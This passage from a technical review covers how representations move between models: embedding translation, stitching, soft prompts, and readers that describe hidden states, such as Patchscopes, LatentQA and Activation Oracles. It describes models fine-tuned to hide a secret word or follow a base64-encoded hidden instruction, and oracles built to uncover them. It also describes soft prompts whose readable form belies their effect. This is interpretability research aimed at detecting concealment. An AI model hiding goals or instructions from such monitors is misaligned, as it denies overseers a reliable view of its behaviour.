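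The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia text, and they did much worse on medical records, where exact matches for the same pairs ranged from 1% to 60%. Translations into the space of CLIP, which was trained partly on images, ranged from close to zero to 35%.

Finding a vector's exact partner also doesn't mean the exact text can be recovered. Jha and colleagues passed translated vectors to an existing system that reconstructs text from embeddings, and asked GPT-4o whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. For the best pairs of models, it answered yes for 80% of company emails. This is a low bar, since any leaked detail counts. One email to someone named John listed a day's trades. Its reconstruction mentioned future transactions and a "John G", so it kept the topic and a name but not the trades. The paper gives no score for reconstructions compared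 with the wrong email, so some of these successes may come from generic business language.

vec2vec was also unreliable. For two models with different foundations, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% exact matches within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The main results come from the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, point out that someone with no matched texts cannot tell which run is best, so they averaged over runs instead. On average, 41% of the candidates lay closer to the translated vector than the correct one did, where chance would give 50%.

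The fault lay in the training, not the vectors. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces vec2vec's neural networks with a linear map that is close to a pure rotation. The method groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two models by comparing the similarities among clusters within each model. It uses the matched clusters as anchors for relative representations, which it uses to pair vectors roughly. It then fits a rotation to these pairs and refines it. On the same five models, Dar reports at least 96% exact matches in every direction. A run takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. On one pair of models, occasional runs still reach only about 90%.

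When Schnaus and colleagues averaged this method over runs in the same way, only 0.03% of candidates ranked above the correct vector. So for general English text, once the vectors are centred and scaled to the same length, these embedding models differ by little more than a rotation. This agreement is stronger than most stitching experiments suggest, but it applies to final vectors built to represent a text's meaning. A language model's middle layers serve other purposes, and nobody in these experiments fed a translated vector into a language model's later layers.

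### From images to language

Schnaus and colleagues extended the approach to images and captions. Their method also matches clusters first, then alternates between pairing individual vectors and fitting a rotation. Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, an average of 15% of the candidates (about 150 out of 1,000 captions, for example) lay closer to a translated vector than its true match did. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs, the figure is 0.06%.

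The translation still carried broad categories. It sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes with 47% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Schnaus and colleagues also used translated captions to guide an image generator that had never trained on captions. The pictures showed roughly the right objects and scenes but often lacked the details. Adding a few matched pairs sharpened the pictures. The method still worked when the photographs and captions came from different collections, so it doesn't depend on hidden pairs in the data, although the average share of closer candidates rose to 24%.

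Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well the translation worked. It predicted good stitches far less well in KLAS, probably because a rotation preserves the geometry that CKA measures, while a stitching layer can change it. Computing CKA requires matched inputs, so people without them can't use it to predict whether a translation is likely to work.

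Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2023), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested whether a language model can use an image model's vectors. They trained a single linear map from a frozen image model to a frozen language model, which received the mapped vectors as part of its prompt. The language model could then caption images and answer questions about them. An image model that had never trained on language conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, as well as models that had, but it was worse at conveying the exact category, such as whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. Captions were far worse when a control image model with random weights was used, so the language model was not simply producing likely text.

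Many multimodal language models now use connectors of this kind, often with a small nonlinear network in place of the linear map. Mai and colleagues used stitching to reduce the resources one such system needs, by giving a language model two vision models that shared their early layers. With 22 shared layers, the system kept 45% of the benefit of adding a complete second vision model and used 4.3% of the extra resources. With 14 shared layers, it kept 84% of the benefit and used 39% of the extra resources. This is a practical saving, but it doesn't test a frozen reader, because they trained the system with the standard recipe for such models and ran no wrong-image control.

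### Features, states and caches between language models

Researchers have moved several kinds of internal object between language models. The most general are features, which are directions in the hidden states that represent some property of the text. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a linear map with an offset to move sets of features between models of different sizes. They concluded that small and large models have largely compatible features. They also moved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour in a chosen way, and found that the vectors kept much of their effect.

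A steering vector is the same whatever the input, so a wrong-input control doesn't apply to it. The equivalent check is to use a random vector of the same length. For the same reason, success with steering shows that two models share a broad direction, such as one for positive or negative tone, but not that one model can pass on what it has computed about a particular question.

The earlier experiments by Cheng, Das and Ramnath and by Zhang and Emu come closer to that, and both included a wrong-input control. Cheng, Das and Ramnath's experiments are good evidence that a cache can carry exact content, but their sender and receiver were copies of the same model, so nothing had to be translated.

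Carrying hidden states between different models has been less successful. The earlier study of mapped states found that a state can resemble the correct one without being usable. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) examined this problem with a fuller set of controls.

### The negative result on Pythia

Pythia is a family of open language models that share a design and split text into tokens the same way. Zhang and Xin used the version with 160 million weights as the sender and the one with 410 million as the receiver. They took the sender's hidden states at layer 8, converted them with a linear map, and inserted them at layer 16 of the receiver. Both layers, chosen before the final runs, are about two-thirds of the way through their models. The test consisted of 396 questions that require combining several facts from a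 passage.

They fitted the map by direct matching, using hidden states scaled to a standard length. It worked well by that measure. The cosine between mapped and correct states averaged 0.97, and the map explained 88% of the variance.

Zhang and Xin inserted the mapped states in two main ways. Replacement removes the receiver's own state at that layer and puts the mapped one in its place. Additive injection keeps the receiver's state and adds a small amount of the mapped one, scaled by 0.01. For comparison, they had the sender write a text message from the passage, and gave the receiver this message and the question without the passage. The table shows how often the receiver's output contained the correct answer as a complete word or phrase:

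| Condition | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone, with passage and question | 8.84 |
| Text message from the sender | 8.33 |
| Additive injection | 9.26 |
| Partial replacement, at strength 0.30 | 4.88 |
| Full replacement | 0.25 |
| Full replacement, length corrected | 0.76 |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.52 |
| Random vector of the correct length | 0.00 |
| All zeros | 0.25 |
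| Receiver's own state, taken out and put back | 8.84 |

Additive injection did slightly better than the receiver alone, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.42 to +1.26 percentage points, so there is no clear gain. Replacement eliminated nearly all the correct answers. Putting back the receiver's own state changed nothing (last row), which rules out a fault in the insertion procedure.

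Part of the problem was that the mapped vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own states. Correcting this recovered only about half a percentage point, so most of the damage had another cause. Zhang and Xin attribute it to remaining errors in the direction or distribution of the mapped states. At equal length, a cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about 23% as long as the state itself, and the receiver's later layers may depend on exactly the part that is wrong.

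The wrong-input control is the row with states from a different question. Zhang and Xin take its low score as a sign that the small remaining signal depends on the right question, but the correct states did no better. In each of the three replacement conditions, the receiver answered between one and three of the 396 questions correctly. The experiment gives no evidence that any question-specific content reached the receiver.

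The result is also only weak evidence that such content couldn't be transferred, because there may have been little useful content to send. In the injection conditions, the receiver already had the passage and question as input. The sender was the smaller model, and its text messages didn't improve results either. Additive injection at a strength of 0.01 was perhaps too weak to help much, even if the mapped states were useful.

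Zhang and Xin limit their claim to one pair of models from one family, one task, one depth and one kind of linear map, with a receiver that answers fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and was not trained to use another model's states. They conclude that a close match between states is not enough to make them usable, and that future maps should probably be trained on how well the receiver performs with the mapped states. They leave open whether language models can communicate through hidden states.

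The vision experiments support that advice. Zhang and Xin fitted their map only to the states at the cut. In Mai and colleagues' models, that method worked less well at early cuts than matching the receiver's final states. A similar change might work for language models, but it would make the wrong-input control even more important, because a map trained through the receiver could learn to trigger good answers without carrying any information from the sender about the question.

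## What do soft prompts show about vectors a model has never met?

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that researchers train directly, without a sender network, and feed to a frozen language model as if they were words. The vectors usually match no word and did not occur during the model's training, yet the model can do a task better with them than with written instructions.

### Training a soft prompt

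For a text of n tokens with embeddings of e numbers each, a language model starts from a table X with n rows and e columns. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put p further rows, the soft prompt P, above X. The model then processes all p + n rows as if they had come from words. Training looks for the P that maximises

Σ log Pr(Y | [P; X])

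where [P; X] is the combined table, Y is the correct output, and the sum runs over the training examples. P starts as random numbers or as the embeddings of some existing words. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how a small change to each number in P would affect the error. It then moves every number a little in the direction that reduces the error. This is ordinary gradient descent, except that the model's own weights stay fixed. The error signal passes back through the whole frozen model, just as it passes back through the receiver in task-loss matching.

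Lester and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models with up to 11 billion weights. A prompt of five vectors for the largest model has only 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, soft prompts for that model matched fine-tuning all its weights, and even a single vector gave strong results. Smaller models needed longer prompts and performed worse than they did with fine-tuning.

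This procedure does not keep the vectors near words. A vocabulary is a few tens of thousands of points in a space that often has thousands of dimensions. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that these points are so sparse that a trained vector will probably end up far from all of them. The model was also trained only on those points, so it may behave erratically between them. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) reported that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warned that comparing the two directly may be misleading.

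### Prompts that translate into the wrong text

The obvious way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the nearest word. According to Patel and colleagues, the result is gibberish, and using it as a prompt loses everything the soft prompt had gained. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, make a stronger claim, that the nearest words can form any text at all. Their waywardness hypothesis says that for every prompt length L, model M and dataset D, there is a small number Δ with the following property. For any text t of L tokens, there is a soft prompt q such that

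|ℓ(q) − ℓ(q*)| < Δ and proj(q) = t

ℓ is the average error on the test data, q* is the best soft prompt of length L, and proj replaces each vector with the word whose embedding has the highest dot product with that vector. The text t may be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. For example, a prompt that makes the model classify the sentiment of reviews could be projected to an instruction to flip the sentiment.

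Suppose, for example, that embeddings have two numbers and the vocabulary has four words, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Call the first one "cat". The vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4) both have their highest dot product with "cat", so both translate into "cat". But if the next layer outputs "positive" when the second number is above zero and "negative" when it is below, the two vectors produce opposite outputs. Infinitely many vectors translate into each word, and a deep network can produce very different outputs for them.

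Khashabi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights. They chose 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection, including a line of computer code. For each text and task, they started the soft prompt at the text's own embeddings. They then trained it on the task with an added penalty for moving away from those embeddings. The table gives averages over all the texts, in percent:

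| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap of nearest words with the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. The differing words were sometimes related to the task, such as "terrible" in a prompt for film reviews, but prompts that matched the irrelevant text exactly did almost as well. Tying the prompts to a correct description of the task lowered accuracy about as much as tying them to an irrelevant text. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy. Very short prompts were harder to control, and with four vectors the overlap fell below 60%.

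These prompts began at the irrelevant text and the penalty held them there, so the experiment shows that wayward prompts exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point, from soft prompts trained for six recent models without such a penalty. In each model, 84 to 100% of the vectors still had their starting word as their nearest word at the end of training. In five of the six, though, the vectors had turned far from that word, with a median cosine of 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

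Both can be true in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose a vector starts at a word embedding of length 1 and training adds a change of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine with the starting word falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32. But the change will usually be almost at right angles to every other word too, so the starting word remains the nearest. The nearest word is then evidence of where training began, but says little about what the vector learned.

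The sixth model, GPT-OSS, was an exception. Its prompt vectors had hardly turned, with a cosine of 0.999, yet a prompt trained for it greatly changed the model's behaviour. Lester and colleagues had found that when a prompt started from the names of the answer categories, those names usually remained the nearest words. Given the newer measurements, this alone is weak evidence that the vectors still mean what the names mean.

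### A good response from an untrained network

The soft prompts described so far were for models that had learned a great deal about language. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, also trained them for a network that had learned nothing. It was a transformer with a single attention layer and random weights, and its task was to predict coin flips. In one version, each sequence came from a coin with its own unknown bias, and every bias was equally likely. The best possible prediction after h heads in n flips is then

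Pr(heads next) = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

so after three heads in four flips the right answer is 4/6. To do this, a network must keep count of the flips. Six trained vectors of 128 numbers each brought the random network close to the best possible performance, while prefixes made of ordinary tokens did little. The same method also worked quite well when each sequence came from one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads.

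The random weights held no concept of a coin or a count, so the vectors had nothing in the network to refer to. Training changed only the 768 numbers of the prefix, using 256,000 sequences. A random attention layer already computes many mixtures of its inputs, and training found vectors that made a useful mixture reach the output. A receiver can therefore respond well to vectors that it doesn't understand in any ordinary sense, so good performance shows only that the vectors suit the receiver. The result resembles the finding that untrained senders can pass a stitching test, except that here the receiver is untrained.

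Performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in training, and soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Predicting coin flips is far simpler than any language task, so these results don't show that soft prompts for real language models work the same way.

The trained networks behaved differently. Genewein and colleagues first trained a transformer on coins of every bias, then trained a six-vector prompt for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The prompt made the network's predictions optimal, which none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips could do. It kept working on sequences of up to 200 flips with only minor losses. But no soft prompt could make this network optimal for the mixture of two coins. The network had learned to narrow its estimate towards a single bias as evidence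 came in, and the mixture requires it to keep two possibilities open. The prompt seems to work through an ability the network already had, and it is limited by that ability. A soft prompt that still works under conditions absent from its training is better evidence that it uses an existing ability than a high score on the training task. However, the single coin was also an easier target than the ones used for the untrained network.

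### Getting descriptions from soft prompts

Even when the words nearest to a soft prompt don't describe it, there may be other ways to put it into language. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had the model describe its own soft prompts. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the model on a soft prompt and copies the prompt's hidden states from one layer into placeholder tokens in a second text. The second text lists descriptions of several other classification tasks, so the model tends to continue it with another description.

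Llama 2 described a soft prompt trained on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". For one trained on news articles, it listed technology, business, sports and world, which are the four correct topics. Descriptions became more accurate as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. The model had the same list of examples whether the prompt was good or bad, so the list alone can't explain this improvement. The soft prompts were trained only to produce correct answers, not to be easy to describe, so the accurate descriptions are independent evidence that the model can extract the task from them.

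InSPEcT also detected some unwanted biases. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, some words happen to be associated with particular answers. "Outside", for example, is associated with the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. When a description contained such a word, the model was more likely to overpredict the associated answer. This is a correlation, and Ramati and colleagues did not test whether changing a description and converting it back into vectors would change the predictions. They also left out the fifth task, sorting questions by type of answer, because both the soft prompts and their descriptions were poor.

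InSPEcT's results depend heavily on which layer the hidden states are taken from and which layer they are inserted into. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report that most pairs of layers produce nonsense and that finding a good one requires searching through 1,024 combinations. The search scores each combination against the correct description, which nobody has for an unknown prompt. When Kongsomjit and colleagues chose the layers using one set of tasks and tested them on others, InSPEcT named none of the correct categories.

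They instead trained a translator on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions, starting from the same Llama 3.1 model that the soft prompts had been made for. One version learned to list the five categories of a classification task, and it named 80% of the categories on new tasks. For a prompt that sorted medicines into analgesic, antifungal, antibiotic, antiviral and antipyretic, it named all but antipyretic. A translator could hardly guess such a list without information from the prompt, so the soft prompt must contain information about the categories.

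A second version of the translator wrote full descriptions of more varied tasks. Kongsomjit and colleagues tested these descriptions by using them as prompts in place of the soft prompts, and scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored 0.70. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or about 32% as much, and InSPEcT's reached 13%. These scores slightly overstate the translator's performance, because for each task the researchers generated ten descriptions and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. But correct descriptions of the tasks did only slightly better as prompts, so most of the gap isn't due to translation errors. Soft prompts evidently help the model in ways that a description of the task does not.

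Some translations were fluent but wrong. For example, the translator described a soft prompt for grading film reviews as one that sorts messages into invitations, requests for retweets and other information. Kongsomjit and colleagues also note that the translator can't explain how a prompt solves its task, because the translator's training data described only the tasks.

A model may be able to write a usable description without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tests a method in which a vision-language model writes descriptions with a soft prompt active, then summarises them into a written prompt for detecting objects in images. The written prompt scored 12.5 on a standard measure of detection accuracy. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the performance came from what the model could work out by itself.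 The soft prompt helped more on aerial images, which the model handled badly, adding 4.1 points.

### What the descriptions leave out

Zhang and colleagues examined one soft prompt more closely. They trained its 256 vectors to make a version of GPT-OSS imitate a second version that had been trained further in mathematics by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct answers. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions. It made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model more often rechecked its intermediate results.

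That effect is easy to describe, but written instructions to question and check each result closed at most 2.1% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message that can be put into words. The evidence is somewhat thin, because they tried only a few short instructions on one model, and a longer text with worked examples might do better. Still, the difference is large enough to show that an accurate description of a vector's effect can leave out most of how the vector produces it.

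*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) suggests that a soft prompt might contain more than a description of the task would cover. The researchers trained soft prompts to make language models rate texts as human annotators had. They conclude that the prompts mix the meaning of the task with the way the annotators used the rating scale and their particular labelling habits, and that their experiments can't separate these parts.

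### Moving soft prompts between models

If soft prompts had a meaning that different models shared, a prompt trained for one model should help another. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two related language models that come in a base and a large size. The models had to fill in facts of 41 kinds, such as a person's place of birth. Wu and colleagues tried four ways of moving a prompt:

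- **Direct copying** feeds the vectors to the second model unchanged.
- **Nearest words** replaces each vector with a word.
- **A trained map** learns to convert the embeddings of shared words from one model to the other, then converts the prompt in the same way.
- **A relative space** describes each vector by its cosines with 8,192 shared words, then searches for a vector in the second model with matching cosines. This adapts the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues.

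The table gives the percentage of facts that the second model got right:

| Prompt moved from and to | Copied | Nearest words | Trained map | Relative space | Written by a person | Trained on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base to RoBERTa base | 0.1 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 20.5 | 46.2 |
| RoBERTa base to BERT base | 0.1 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 50.6 |
| BERT large to RoBERTa large | 6.3 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 41.1 |
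| RoBERTa large to BERT large | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 32.2 | 52.0 |

Copying a soft prompt directly into another model fails, as it does for hidden states. The relative space works best for all four pairs, so a prompt's position among familiar words carries some meaning from one model to the other. But the transfer loses much, and only one of the four transferred prompts beat a prompt written by a person. The method itself isn't the main cause, because when Wu and colleagues used it to carry a prompt for BERT base out of the model and back, accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 49.8%.

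Prompts from the large models transferred worse than those from the base models. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more soft prompts that work equally well, so the one training happens to find is more specific to that model. This agrees with the finding that waywardness grows with model size.

A map trained through the second model can do better, but it is harder to interpret. In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to convert soft prompts for RoBERTa into prompts for the largest T5. A network trained only on laptop reviews to match T5's own prompt for that task worked on those reviews, but was no better than a random prompt on nearly everything else. When it was trained to improve T5's performance on the task instead, it also worked on other kinds of review. It reached 82.9% accuracy on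 IMDB film reviews, compared with 96.5% for a prompt trained on T5 directly. On tasks that involved comparing sentences, it still performed about as well as a random prompt.

The second result doesn't establish that meaning transfers between similar tasks, though it looks that way. A map that ignored its input and always produced a good T5 prompt for judging reviews could give much the same pattern, because prompts for similar tasks often work for each other, as Su and colleagues found. They also found that the overlap in the neurons two prompts activated was a better guide to whether one could replace the other than the distance between their vectors, so here, as with CKA, a vector's effect on the receiver matters more than its position.

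### When hidden states become like soft prompts

Training shapes a soft prompt's vectors to get good answers from one particular receiver, but it shapes a hidden state to help the sender's own later layers. If a researcher copies a hidden state into a receiver without training anything, nobody has searched for vectors that happen to work there. If the receiver then responds well only when the state comes from the right input, that is evidence that it can use the state's content.

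Training a stitching layer on the task loss removes much of this difference, because the layer's output is now optimised against the receiver. A linear stitching layer with an offset computes

Wh + b

where h is the sender's state. If training sets W to zero, the receiver gets the same vector b for every input, and b is simply a soft prompt inserted partway through the network. Part of any improvement may therefore come from b. A researcher can measure that part by training b alone or with a wrong-input control. Even the part that depends on h may be an arbitrary pairing of sender states with vectors that trigger the right answers, as when a digit classifier learned to name colours. Direct matching avoids both problems to some extent.

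Training the reader instead of the map has a similar effect. The sender's hidden states stay the same, but training changes the reader until it gives the desired descriptions. Its success on descriptions like those in its training data is then as unsurprising as a soft prompt's success on the task it was trained for. Tests are more informative when they use facts that vary between hidden states, that the reader could not guess, and that it was never trained to report.

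## How do language models learn to describe hidden states?

A language model used as the receiver can describe a hidden state in sentences, including properties that nobody listed in advance, whereas a stitched classifier can only output one of its labels. The simplest receivers of this kind are copies of the target model with no further training. Later designs train the copy on increasingly broad tasks, which makes it better at reading hidden states but makes its output harder to interpret.

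### Reading without training

In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues run a model on one text and record one token's hidden state at one layer. Then they run the model on a second text that contains a placeholder, replace the placeholder's state with the recorded one, and let the model continue. The second text is designed to make the model put the state into words. One version reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the question mark is the placeholder. The pattern encourages the model to continue with whatever word the inserted state represents. InSPEcT, the method for describing soft prompts, works the same way.

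The method has five adjustable parts: the second text, the placeholder's position, the reading model, the layer that receives the state, and a function applied to the state before it is inserted. When the reading model is a copy of the target, the function usually leaves the state unchanged. When the reading model is a different model, the function can be a trained linear map with an offset, which is a stitching layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite the early stitching experiments as a special case of moving states between models.

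They compared the method with two older tools. The logit lens takes a state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns final states into word probabilities. The tuned lens does the same after applying a linear map fitted to reproduce the final state, so the map is in effect a directly matched stitching layer between two layers of one model. In all four models tested, the method with the "cat → cat" text predicted the target's next word better than either lens from layer 10 onwards.

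Other second texts prompt the model for a description. When Vicuna 13B, an open language model, read "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token's state in the first two layers produced the description "Country in the United Kingdom". The state at layer 5 produced a description of a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the state at layer 6 produced one of Diana herself, with her dates and her humanitarian work. This suggests that the last token's state gradually takes in the earlier words. The dates are weaker evidence about the state, because the model reading it could have recalled them once it recognised Diana. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the state did not contain.

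Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, independently developed a similar method. They put the state into five placeholders at layer 3 of Llama 2 70B, ask the model to summarise the message, and start its reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The model often keeps writing after it has run out of things to report, so they score each word by how much it depends on the inserted state:

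relevance = Pr(word | earlier words, state inserted) − Pr(word | earlier words, no state inserted)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the state and 0.01 without it, its relevance is the difference, 0.89. If "attraction" has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, its relevance is only 0.02, because the words before it already make it likely.

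Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on descriptions of simple game worlds. They took the hidden state at the last mention of an object and asked the model which of two conditions the object was in. The model was right 60 to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples was about as accurate as the model.

Untrained readers are unreliable because they receive vectors in places where such vectors never occurred during training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that this can distort or lose important parts of the state. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an example with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers averaged the hidden states for a scientific document and inserted the result into a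 prompt. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that began a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of its 500 outputs collapsed into repetition and the rest reflected the document only weakly.

### Training a copy to answer questions

A language model can learn to describe hidden states by training on them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a model on hidden states paired with questions and answers, much as researchers train models to answer questions about images.

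The difficulty is knowing the right answers, since nobody can look at a hidden state and see what it contains. Pan and colleagues get around this by planting the answer in the text. They have a commercial language model write an instruction, such as to sound briefly triumphant and arrogant in the next reply, along with a question about the assistant's manner and a suitable answer. The target model processes the instruction, and the reader receives the target's hidden states and the question. Training then minimises

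−Σ log Pr(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q, h)

where h is the hidden state or states, q is the question and aₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. This is the ordinary training loss for language models, with hidden states as an additional input.

In some examples, the reader gets only the hidden states from the user's later message, or from that message and the reply. It doesn't get the instruction's states, so it has to use whatever information about the instruction remains in the later ones.

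In stitching terms, this amounts to fine-tuning the receiver, which gives it a lot of freedom. Barez and colleagues warn that a reader trained on too few or too similar examples may memorise superficial links between states and answers.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks and then tested them on tasks very different from their training. A prompt for one of their readers, called oracles, gives the number of the layer that the states came from, then one question mark per state as a placeholder, then a question. For three states from layer 18 of a model reading a film review, it might be

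Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one of the target's states to each placeholder's own state:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's state, v is the target's state, and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (80, −60), which has length 100. Dividing v by its length gives (0.8, −0.6), and multiplying by 5 gives (4, −3), so h′ is (7, 1). If v were ten times longer, h′ would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's state but not its length, and it can take states from different layers without adjustment.

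Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's state with the vector, as Pan and colleagues do. During training, the states at those positions grew to as much as 100,000 times their original length. Adding the vector to the placeholder's state instead solved the problem.

The open-model oracles were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a small correction, the product of two narrow trained matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and the width of 64 used here, the correction has about 524,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix. Switching the corrections off turns the oracle back into the target model, so one copy of the model in memory can serve as both.

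The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Nearby text (600,000).** The oracle gets states from a passage and predicts up to 50 tokens that come just before or after it. Any text can supply examples, because the answer is part of the text.
- **Yes-or-no questions (336,000).** These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for example, whether a statement is true or a review is positive.
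- **Questions about instructions (64,000).** These use the data from LatentQA.

Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for an oracle with 8 billion weights.

The main tests used target models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the hidden-word test, each of 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The word was not in the prompt or the fine-tuning data. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the target's states for a prompt demanding the word, and asked it for the secret word. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box baseline (an earlier method with access to the model's internals). In a second test, versions of Llama 3.3 70B received an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle recovered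 the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best white-box baseline.

The hidden-word result is better evidence than the encoded-instruction result that the oracle reads the target's states. Training used only the original Gemma model, so the oracle could only have learned the words from the target's states. The encoded instruction was in the target's input, so an oracle that recovered the string might have decoded the instruction on its own.

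The oracle named the wrong word about four times in five, and its success depended on which states it received. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions found 4.4% of the words when given the states for the whole prompt, but 21.6% when given just the state at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. An investigator who doesn't know the secret word has no easy way to tell which token's state will work best.

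More varied training generally helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training, from none to the full set, across twelve combinations of model and test, and the full set did best in ten. To check whether variety mattered as well as quantity, they trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The oracle trained with 60% of its examples on nearby text did better on most measures than the one trained only on questions.

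### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Question-and-answer training requires answers that researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder doesn't, because it judges a description by whether a second model can use it to rebuild the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models for this. The verbalizer V takes a hidden state h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R sees only the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average of

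‖h − R(z)‖²

over many hidden states. The verbalizer has the same design as the target. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer the states came from, and a trained linear map with an offset converts its state at the last token into the final vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out why it needs this map: a copy of the target that has read a description of a state is not itself in that state.

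The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the states lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the reconstructions at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the correct states, the score is 0.70.

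Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer state as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the target's state at the last token, and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to read each text and list what a language model would be thinking about at that point. For a text that ended at "the Annals of the Jos", the summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the states, and the reconstructor to produce the states from the summaries. The score after this stage is about 0.3 to 0.4.

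The verbalizer is first trained on guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 makes from the text, without access to the hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict each state from the verbalizer's description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because its output is a series of chosen words and the error signal can't pass back through a choice as it can through a frozen receiver. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

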